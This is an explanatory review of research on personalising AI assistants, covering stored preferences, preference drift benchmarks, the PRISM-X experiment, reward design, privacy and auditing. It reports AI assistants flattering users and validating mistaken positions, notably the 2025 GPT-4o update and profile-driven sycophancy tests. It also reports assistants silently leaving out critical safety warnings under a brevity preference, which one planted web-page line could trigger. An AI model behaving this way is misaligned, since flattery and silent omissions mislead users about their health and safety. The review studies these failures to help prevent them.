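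A stored preference can also lead an assistant to omit information that the user needs. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a preference for short answers led models to leave out critical items, mostly without any sign that something was missing. For example, a patient who once asked for short answers about recipes could get a short answer about HbA1c that omits the warning about anaemia. Over 100 scenarios, the effect ranged from 0.07 to 0.49 on the study's overall measure for five models, with Gemini the most affected. The effect also occurred when the model had written the note about brevity itself, and for some models a single line planted in a web page was enough to cause it.

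### When the stored preference is out of date

Many preferences last, but some fade. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tracked 1,554 interests in records of what real users clicked on and returned to. Users kept coming back to the same category in 77% of cases, and the interest faded in 13%. A memory that never changes would work for the lasting interests but gradually become outdated as others faded.

An old statement left in storage can cause errors even when the user has announced a change. Turowski (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models four statements, one of which was the current fact. Replacing an unrelated statement with an obsolete version of that fact cut accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% for the newer and larger Qwen3-14B. *When Context Changes* (2026) found that moving a mention of an old preference closer to the question raised a small Qwen model's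 share of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%, even though the mention said the preference was no longer current. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either position. The problem with announced changes therefore seems to shrink as models improve.

Better notes can help too. *HabitusMem* (2026) stores each preference with the situations it applies to and whether it still holds. In a small test, an assistant using these notes answered ten out of ten questions correctly about preferences that apply only when the user is alone, up from seven. But when users had withdrawn a preference altogether, it answered only one question in ten correctly, even though the notes recorded the withdrawal. With plain notes, it answered none of these correctly.

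Preference changes are harder to learn when users don't announce them. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often life events change what people want. Over 13 weeks, 160 people described events they had planned, rated six preferences each event might affect, and rated them again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may not be due to the events, since people's ratings also vary when nothing has happened.

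The team then generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. One user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks, but mentions only the new job. Models had to choose which of five answers fits the user now, and when a preference had changed, the options included one that fits the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because the team kept only questions that five models, including some of the 25, had answered wrongly without the conversation history.

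The main results are limited evidence about how models handle changing preferences, because most of the difficulty lay in working out what the user wanted at all. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. The models picked the outdated option in 29.2% of their errors, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the wrong options.

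In a follow-up with newer models, Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the conversations relevant to 200 questions about changed preferences. The models scored 27.0% and 58.0%, no better than with the full six months. Adding one sentence where the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. People can often infer the change without that sentence. When three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the life event, a majority picked the intended new preference for 86.7% of 60 questions.

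Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2% when it was given text retrieved by matching words instead of the full history. The search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking the same amount of text at random would have found it for 22.1%. A remark about a new job has few words in common with a question about whether it is better to be respected or liked.

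An assistant could ask for the missing sentence. If a patient mentions starting a nursing course, it could briefly ask whether they now want the diagnostic range and the sources of error. But asking after every such event would soon become tiresome, because about five in six don't produce a change of this kind, by *HorizonBench*'s measure.

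## Do real people prefer models trained on their own judgements?

Real people slightly prefer models trained on their own judgements to models trained on everyone's. Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM participants back to try models trained on the ratings they had given two years earlier. Participants clearly preferred both these models and models trained on everyone's ratings to a generic one, but the advantage of using their own data was small and disappeared on some measures.

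### Four models, side by side

The 530 people who returned in September 2025 came from 52 countries and spent an average of 52 minutes on the experiment. Each of them compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The generic model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with no further training.
- The pooled model was the same Llama model after ordinary DPO on the choices of all PRISM participants.
- The personal model learned from the same choices, but personalised DPO also gave it a user embedding for each participant.
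- The prompted model had no further training, but its system prompt described the participant. For some people the description contained only demographic details. For others it also included their own statement of how an AI should behave and a summary of their past choices, written by GPT-4o.

Participants completed four rounds. They talked about anything they liked in one round, and about their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing in the other three. Wellbeing was not a topic in the original study. In each round, the participant wrote an opening message, saw the four models' replies side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. They also stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each model, up to $10, although nobody bought one.

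| Model | Favourite first reply | Odds of ranking first after the conversation, relative to generic | Rating, relative to generic | How personalised it felt, relative to generic | Weekly price, relative to generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.60 | +4.33 | +5.54 | +$0.33 |
| Personal | 31.8% | 1.70 | +5.78 | +6.99 | +$0.43 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.61 | −3.88 | −$0.22 |

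The ratings, including those for how personalised a model felt, are out of 100. If people had chosen at random, each model would have received 25% of the first choices.

Participants found the pooled model almost as personalised as the personal model, though it had no information about them. They found the prompted model, which was given a description of them, the least personalised of the four. How personalised a model feels is therefore poor evidence of whether it has information about the user. In 79.4% of rounds, participants picked the same reply as the most personalised and as the one they liked best.

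### A gap of 1.46 points

The pooled model showed about three-quarters of the personal model's advantage in ratings. Using each participant's own data added only 1.46 points, though this difference was statistically significant. The two models' final rankings did not differ significantly, and participants ranked the personal model above the pooled one in 51% of direct comparisons (±2 percentage points). The gap in first choices was larger, at 3.3 percentage points, but its significance was borderline.

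Technical faults make even the 1.46-point gap uncertain. About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message in place of a reply, and the pooled model had more of these errors than the other models. An error in the first reply lowered a model's score by about 56 points. The main analysis adjusts for errors statistically. When Kirk and colleagues instead removed the affected data, the gap shrank to between 0.4 and 0.9 points, depending on how much they removed.

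It is also unclear whether the remaining gap comes from personal data. The personal model had an embedding for each participant, but it was also trained differently from the pooled model. Comparing it with a model that used a stranger's embedding would have separated the two effects, but participants never saw such a model.

Participants said they would pay about ten cents a week more for the personal model than for the pooled one, or roughly $5 a year. A developer who paid users for 30 comparisons at the rates Community Alignment paid its raters would need about three to nine years to recover the money. Hypothetical prices are a rough guide and the difference was borderline, but it suggests that the personal data added little.

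Some people could still have gained a lot, whatever the average. A model that suits half of its users much better and the other half slightly worse could also win about half of its comparisons. Four rankings per person are too few to identify the people who gained.

### Longer answers

The two trained models also wrote longer first replies, averaging 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. People often prefer longer answers, and here each additional 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57. If raters in the training data favoured longer answers, DPO would have trained the models to write them, and participants might then have preferred the trained models only because their replies were longer.

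To estimate what would happen if the answers were equally long, Kirk and colleagues added length to their statistical models. These are the advantages over the generic model before and after the correction:

| Measure | Pooled | Personal | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being the favourite first reply | 1.31 → 1.02 | 1.46 → 1.14 | 0.80 → 0.98 |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation | 1.60 → 1.19 | 1.70 → 1.19 | 0.80 → 1.00 |
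| Rating | +4.33 → +2.54 | +5.78 → +3.26 | −3.61 → −1.96 |

The correction removes nearly half of each trained model's advantage in ratings. It also removes the prompted model's disadvantage in first choices and rankings, so participants seem to have marked that model down mainly for its short replies.

For rankings and ratings, the length correction may remove too much. People write more to a model they like, so longer conversations are partly a result of preference. The first reply avoids this problem because the participant has not yet responded to any model. On that measure, the pooled model's advantage almost vanishes, while the personal model keeps a small one that is barely distinguishable from chance.

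Kirk and colleagues take the personal model's remaining advantage as a sign that the embeddings captured something besides a preference for long answers. The first choices partly support this. But in the final rankings, the pooled model, which has no embeddings, has the same corrected odds as the personal model.

Singh and colleagues controlled for length in their human test of FSPO by telling the unpersonalised model to write about 250 words, the average length of FSPO's answers. This is cleaner than correcting for length statistically, because participants see answers of similar length. But some people do want longer or shorter answers, so the test leaves out any benefit from personalising length.

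### Flattery and friendliness

Training also changed how the models behaved. GPT-5.4 graded every conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. Sycophancy meant excessive agreement and flattery, and relationship-seeking meant acting as a friend instead of a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. Specificity meant concrete advice suited to the user's situation, and opinionatedness meant taking clear positions.

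| Trait | Change in the two trained models | Effect of one more point on a conversation's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | None |

The last column adjusts for length and the other traits. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate that greater specificity would add 2.2 points to a trained model's rating, while sycophancy and relationship-seeking together would add about 1.8. These are correlations, so they don't prove that flattery caused the higher ratings, but participants did tend to reward it. The trained models were still only mildly sycophantic, with the personal model averaging highest at 3.09 out of 10.

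Most users would want more specificity. Sycophancy is harder to defend, and its drawbacks can't become apparent in a two-minute conversation. If someone asks for advice after a quarrel and the model tells them they were right, they may rate the conversation highly and regret following the advice a week later. The experiment collected only the rating, so it would have missed the regret.

### Why did personal data add so little?

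Participants may have supplied too few judgements. The median was 19 comparisons, and training went through the data only once. Each embedding was a weighted mix of ten shared vectors, which limited how finely the model could distinguish participants. However, Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal weights even for raters who had supplied many more judgements.

The candidate answers may have been a greater obstacle, since most of a PRISM participant's comparisons were between two replies from the same model. In the Community Alignment team's tests, a model learned little from thousands of perfectly consistent choices by GPT-4o between PRISM's original answers, but much more when the answers were deliberately varied. A model will learn even less from an ordinary person's nineteen choices between similar answers.

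Kirk and colleagues had expected that training on people who want contradictory things might make a model worse for each of them, but the pooled model comfortably beat the generic one. They favour shared tastes as an explanation, since most people apparently liked the same improvements, such as more specific answers. This explains why pooled training worked well, but it doesn't show that people have few individual preferences left to learn.

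Other evidence suggests that they do have such preferences. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked language models separately for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena and found that the overall ranking was a poor guide to most users' own rankings. Some of the mismatch must be noise, because each user's votes are spread thinly over many models. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) tested an assistant that offers help unasked. It suggests that data from a large population can show that people differ on matters such as when the assistant should interrupt, but only a user's own data can show what that user prefers.

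The pooled model may also have adapted to individuals based on their messages. Gârbacea and colleagues found that users' preferences among models were related to the topics and writing style of their questions, and a pooled model can learn such patterns without being given users' identities.

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this idea. Its 1,000 test cases come from the logs of a widely used Chinese assistant, and each includes a user profile with facts such as age, region and education. Models calibrated on real users' feedback chose the answers written with the profile in only 45.2% of cases, or 49.9% when every user group had equal weight. The profile helped most when the conversation had so far revealed little about the user. No users judged these answers, and the profiles were much cruder than a record of someone's choices.

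Kirk and colleagues suggest a version of this explanation in which returning participants raised the same subjects as before, in the same style, so the pooled model had already learned what suited them. The results for each topic partly test this. The personal model led by about 1.6 rating points on emotional wellbeing, the new topic, which is close to its overall lead. If the pooled model had relied on familiar subjects, it should have fallen further behind on this topic, although participants' writing style could still have identified them to the model.

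The personal model led by 1.8 points on values and 2.7 on controversial subjects, while the pooled model led by about a quarter of a point when participants could talk about anything. This pattern would make sense if personal data matters most where people disagree, but the differences between topics could be due to chance.

Changing tastes are a less likely explanation. The share of participants who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3% between the two studies, yet 92% still endorsed the instructions they had written for an AI in 2023. When invited to revise them, 47% did, mostly with small edits. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42.2% to 49.8%. But the instructions express broad wishes, which someone can keep while their taste in particular answers changes.

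The similarity of the answers has the most direct evidence of these explanations, but several could be true at once. A new experiment could separate them by collecting more judgements per person on more varied answers, then inviting the same people back.

### Small models and simple prompts

The experiment is weak evidence about how well the leading assistants of late 2026 could personalise their answers. The trained models had 8 billion parameters and learned from short answers written by 2023 models. All four models were also instructed to answer in about 50 words, which leaves little room to vary the structure or depth of an explanation. For example, a nurse and a patient who ask about the same blood test might want nearly the same 50-word answer, even if they would want very different 300-word answers.

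The prompted model's poor results are even harder to generalise. Kirk and colleagues did not optimise its prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with leading models. Here, though, participants rated the prompted version with 70 billion parameters six points lower than the one with 8 billion, and the richer description did no better than demographic details alone. These results don't show that memory features or custom instructions make commercial assistants worse.

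### Do other tests with real users agree?

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a longer experiment at Google DeepMind, also found that personalised prompts did not make people like a model more. In the experiment, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations. Another's received a profile based on a long survey about the participant's personality, life and habits. The third group's chatbot received neither.

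Participants noticed the personalisation, unlike those who used the prompted model in PRISM-X. But they did not find the personalised chatbots more useful, competent or appropriate than the ordinary one, or feel closer to them. All three groups came to see their chatbot as more useful and competent over the five days, so without the third group, familiarity could have looked like a benefit of personalisation.

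After the first session, people with personalised chatbots were less inclined to follow the advice, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The chatbots meant to use earlier conversations had none yet, only instructions to personalise. Akbulut and colleagues therefore suggest that the instructions may have caused the difference.

The team designed the study to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations or more. The personal model's lead over the pooled one in PRISM-X was only about 0.07 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a benefit of that size. It also tested only information in the prompt, not training on people's own judgements.

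Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier trial, also led by Kirk, in which giving a chatbot access to past conversations did not make it more appealing, although people became more likely to see it as a friend. This fits *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which found that using personal details freely made answers less popular.

Tests of systems that learn from people's choices have had better results, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from personalisation. Like FSPO's, the human test in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* did not include a model trained on pooled preferences. Its 25 participants compared GPT-4o's ordinary answers with answers that the system had picked from a large set to suit them. If PRISM-X had compared the personal model only with the generic one, the personal model's 5.78-point lead would have looked like strong evidence for personalisation.

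UserAlign's larger gains came on a much easier task. Its participants made comparisons about the same question the system then answered, whereas PRISM participants' ratings from 2023 were used to predict what they would want in new conversations two years later.

Real users also notice faults that automated judges miss. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) reports this in an online study of a personalised research assistant, and concludes that simulated tests are useful only as a first step.

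### Which methods do people accept?

After the conversations, Kirk and colleagues described six ways of personalising an assistant. Participants rated each one for usefulness, comfort and how much control it left them. These are the averages out of 100:

| Source of information | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Instructions the user writes | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
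| Demographic details | 61 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements, through a camera | 36 |

The two methods that ask users directly averaged 74.2, while the four that infer preferences averaged 52.5. Some of that gap is due to the camera, since the other three methods that infer preferences averaged about 58. Chat history, which commercial memory features rely on, scored within nine points of ratings. Participants considered it useful but thought it gave them less control.

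These people had twice volunteered to rate AI answers for pay, so they may mind the work less than most users would. The survey also didn't ask them to weigh a method's acceptability against the effort it takes, and someone who approves of rating answers in principle may not want to do it a hundred times.

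## Which behaviour should not be fitted to the individual?

Fitting a model to one person's taste can damage abilities that the person still relies on, such as judging which answer is safe or correct. Dong and colleagues call this loss the personalisation tax. To measure it, they took an existing reward model that was good at judging safety and reasoning, and trained copies of it further on the choices in their three datasets. Some copies learned from one user and others from everyone's pooled choices. The team then retested them on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better. These are the percentages of pairs that the models judged correctly:

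| Further training | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 84 | 96 |
| Reddit TL;DR, one user | 93 | 84 | 97 |
| Reddit TL;DR, pooled | 87 | 83 | 95 |
| Personal-LLM, one user | 88 | 83 | 94 |
| Personal-LLM, pooled | 83 | 75 | 91 |
| P-SOUPS, one user | 82 | 77 | 76 |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 70 | 58 | 65 |

Training a model on one user's preferences did no harm with the Reddit data, which comes from real people, but did considerable harm with P-SOUPS, whose simulated users disagree about almost everything. Dong and colleagues summarise this harm as a decline of up to 20% in safety and reasoning. For single-user models, however, the 20-point fall was in ordinary chat, while safety fell by at most 10 points and reasoning by at most 7.

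Pooled training did more damage than single-user training on all three datasets, so "personalisation tax" is a misleading name. The damage seems to come from retraining on choices that have little to do with safety or correctness.

Strong disagreement probably increases the loss because fitting the choices changes the reward model more. When five raters all prefer the same summary, it is often the more accurate or complete one. The reward model already scores such answers highly, so training changes little. In P-SOUPS, a user may choose an answer because it suits a PhD student or because it is unfriendly. Fitting these choices takes larger changes, and nothing in the data penalises the model for losing its ability to recognise safe answers. Pooling users' choices adds contradictions, which push the best-fitting gap between two answers' scores towards zero, as with the nurse and the patient.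 Training then weakens the model's ability to tell answers apart. Three datasets are too few to confirm this explanation, especially as the two with the most disagreement are also the simulated ones.

### Pleasing users and serving them

Even a reward model that predicted someone's choices perfectly could make an assistant worse, because people sometimes like answers that are bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after completing the release.

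OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several weighted reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of the user made the sycophancy worse.

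Testing before the release relied on the same kind of evidence. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and sided with the users. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

Everyone received the same GPT-4o, so this was not a failure of personalised alignment. But a personalised assistant could learn from the same kind of ratings, with fewer judgements from other people to balance them. In PRISM-X, training on participants' ratings also made models slightly more sycophantic.

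Information about the user can have a similar effect without any training. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks. They then asked five models for advice about ten conflicts in which a Reddit community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

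| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the student's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile increased sycophancy far more than the full conversations did. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may matter more than the profile's information. If so, developers could reduce the effect by changing the instruction.

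Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for simulated users, and counted agreement as a fault only where the user's claim called for correction. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to what the profile revealed about the user. The wide range suggests that personalisation doesn't have to make a model much more sycophantic.

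### Who sets the limits, and on what?

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) proposes three layers of rules, in which a lower layer can't override a higher one. The law comes first and forbids, for example, child abuse material and incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own limits. One may allow an assistant with far-left or far-right values, and another only centrist ones. Users control the rest, such as reading level and style.

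This scheme settles who decides but leaves companies a great deal to decide. Gârbacea instead sorts the behaviour itself into three categories. The last column applies them to the question about an HbA1c of 6.1%:

| Treatment | Examples | In an answer about HbA1c |
|---|---|---|
| Free to vary | Style, tone, length, format and level of expertise | Everyday words for the patient, technical terms for the nurse |
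| Varies with safeguards | Contested values, sensitive subjects, vulnerable users and emotionally charged situations | How to discuss the risk of diabetes with someone who is frightened |
| Same for everyone | Facts, safety-critical information and protection of other people | A reading of 6.1% is above normal but below the diabetes range |

The safeguards include telling users how the assistant adapts to them, letting them override it, and preventing it from reinforcing harmful patterns.

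Gârbacea justifies these divisions by arguing that style mainly affects the user, while inaccurate or dangerous answers also affect others. That is a good reason to refuse to help someone harm others, but it doesn't fully explain why facts should stay the same for every user, since a false answer about a patient's own blood test may harm nobody else. A better reason is that the patient asked in order to find out what the result means, and a pleasing falsehood wouldn't tell them.

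### A patient who wants no health warnings

A patient might tell the assistant to stop giving health warnings. Gârbacea would let style vary between users but not safety-critical information, and this request concerns both.

The assistant can safely drop some warnings, such as a reminder to consult a doctor at the end of every answer. But if the patient has mentioned being anaemic, they need to know that anaemia can distort HbA1c in order to understand their result. An answer that omits this misleads them even if every sentence is true. An adult can reasonably decline a warning they have already heard, but a general request to leave out warnings doesn't mean they would decline one that is new to them.

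Other warnings protect more than one person. *Remembered as Brief* includes a user with an attached garage who asks where to run a generator out of the rain. Carbon monoxide could kill everyone in the house, so one occupant can't waive the warning for the rest.

In the same study, even a milder request, the stored line "prefers short, simple answers", raised the share of answers missing a critical item from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Across five models, 78–96% of these incomplete answers didn't indicate that anything was missing. Short answers can still include critical items, since the same Gemini model once fitted the generator's distance warning into a 23-word answer.

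The study also tested two remedies on users whose stored profile described them as anxious and fond of brevity, and who asked the assistant to keep things simple. The first told the model never to omit important information and to say when details were missing. This almost eliminated silent omissions, but much of the content was still missing, and Gemini's share of incomplete answers fell only from 68% to 58%. In the second, the model listed the must-know points from the user's circumstances and question, without seeing their preferences, and then wrote the answer. This restored more of the content in four of the five models.

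For the patient who wants no warnings, an assistant working this way could mention the anaemia in one clause, leave out the routine cautions and tell the patient that it has left them out.

The points a user must know depend on their circumstances, so applying the same standard to everyone can require personal information. In *Safer for Whom?* (2026), three models answered questions related to eating disorders with and without a short biography of the user. The biography raised safety scores by six to eight points, probably because ordinary health advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. It lowered scores in one category, which concerned stereotyped views of these disorders.

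Some users also want more protection than the common standard provides. *SafeCRS* (2026) gives the example of horror films, which may be unsuitable for someone with a history of trauma. A reasonable rule would let users add protections freely but remove them only within fixed limits. However, *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026), which adapts toxicity filters to individuals, warns that an overly strict filter can suppress dialects and reclaimed slurs.

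### Combining a fixed part with a personal part

The simplest way to train an assistant on both a common standard and a personal preference is to add two rewards:

r(x, y, u) = s(x, y) + λ × p(x, y, u)

Here s is the shared score, p is the personal score and λ sets how much the personal score counts. Suppose an accurate answer has a shared score of 2 and a personal score of 0, while a flattering one has scores of 1 and 3. With λ = 0.2, the accurate answer scores higher, at 2.0 to 1.6. With λ = 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, at 2.5 to 2.0. For any positive λ, a high enough personal score can outweigh the shared one, so the shared standard is never a firm limit. OpenAI's combination of reward signals had the same weakness.

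The shared score can also be wrong. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on many people's choices between sequences of actions learned their common safety standards, but also gave extra reward for pursuing the majority's favourite target. AI judges can introduce other errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for "supportiveness", and the rules penalised answers that challenged the user's position, although the request hadn't mentioned agreement.

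A developer can instead treat safety as a limit and maximise the personal score within it:

maximise E p(x, y, u), subject to E c(x, y) ≤ δ

E is the average over all users and requests, c is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, and δ is the share of unsafe answers the developer will tolerate. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses a similar limit and notes that a looser tolerance can lead to occasional violations.

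An average limit also doesn't determine which users receive the unsafe answers. With δ = 0.001, an assistant could give every user one unsafe answer in a thousand, or give one user in a thousand nothing but unsafe answers. Maximising personal scores favours the second outcome, because breaking the rule raises scores most for users whose preferences conflict with it. The limit therefore needs to apply to each user separately.

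*One Adapts to Any* suggests pairing personal rewards with a shared safety model that filters out unsafe answers. Developers can test this filter separately, but it blocks only the problems it can detect. Unless it also checks for missing information, it would pass a short answer about HbA1c that omits the anaemia warning. The paper adds that errors in a personal reward may be easier for models to exploit, because the reward comes from limited and possibly narrow feedback.

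### Privacy

Conversations about everyday subjects also pose a privacy risk. Jain and colleagues had two models describe each student's political views from the two weeks of chats, which were mostly about everyday matters such as coursework and food. By the students' own ratings, GPT-4.1 Mini's description was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%. People may be generous when they rate a vague description of themselves, but a commercial assistant may have years of conversations to draw on.

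Local training offers a partial solution. In federated learning, each device trains on its own user's data and sends back only changes to the shared model. These changes can still reveal something about the data, so developers can add random noise, a technique called differential privacy. The noise hides each person's contribution, but it also makes rare preferences harder to learn, and pooled training already serves the people who hold them worst.

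A user's personal weights can stay on their device without added noise. If the assistant runs on a company's servers, the device can use the weights to choose among several candidate answers, but the company still sees the questions.

Gârbacea also wants users to be able to view, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes similar controls, plus a way for users to limit what the system keeps. The law already requires some of this. According to Loomba and Leong's *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026), European law gives people a right to correct inaccurate personal data, and California's privacy law counts inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information.

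These rights are easier to exercise over written notes or FaST's named properties than over a user embedding. Deleting someone's weights doesn't remove what the shared part of the model learned from their choices.

### Narrower answers

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models on 100 open-ended requests for advice, combined with profiles of 50 people. For each person and request, they identified the options that would be useful to that person and checked how many the answers mentioned. On average, the models mentioned 81% of the useful options without the profile and 43% with it. GPT-5.4's share fell from 87% to 34%. The options that disappeared depended partly on the person's gender, age and health, often in line with stereotypes.

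Someone who asks for advice may prefer two good suggestions to ten, so a shorter list isn't necessarily worse. But users won't notice that an option is missing if they have never heard of it, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that the selection was good. Having the models first check whether the personal information was necessary helped only a little. With this check, GPT-5.4 Mini's share of useful options rose from 39% to 45% when it had both a profile and past conversations.

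The models also adjusted their positions to suit the user. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite position. Kirk and colleagues warn that such adaptation could confirm people's biases and deepen divisions across society.

Gârbacea replies that assistants tuned on pooled preferences also narrow opinion. She cites research in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. She proposes satisfying preferences only within limits that guarantee some diversity of viewpoint. She also notes that many people don't want to live in a filter bubble, and an assistant can learn that preference too. Learning preferences wouldn't protect someone who wants only agreement, so the guarantee has to be part of the fixed standard.

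### Can anyone audit a million versions?

If each user's assistant behaves differently, regulators and researchers can't test one model and assume that the results apply to everyone. In Jain and colleagues' tests, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sycophantic of the five models without context, but its sycophancy increased the most when it had a memory profile. Faults may also be harder to notice. OpenAI recognised the problem with GPT-4o within two days of releasing it to everyone, but reports of a fault in only a few personal versions could look like unrelated complaints.

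Gârbacea answers that pooled assistants already behave inconsistently across users and contexts, and that personalisation can leave a common core of behaviour for auditors to check. Auditors could ask the same question with many profiles and test whether the required facts and refusals stay the same. *Remembered as Brief* uses a similar method, changing only the stored preference between tests. Testing 300 randomly chosen profiles gives a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one profile in 100. Finding a fault that affects one in 1,000 with the same probability takes about 3,000 profiles.

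Random sampling requires access to real profiles, which conflicts with keeping them private. Volunteers could donate theirs, as the 38 students did, but people willing to share their chats may differ from those who aren't. Developers could also let auditors run tests on users' devices and receive only the pass or fail results, but that would make it harder to work out why a particular version failed.
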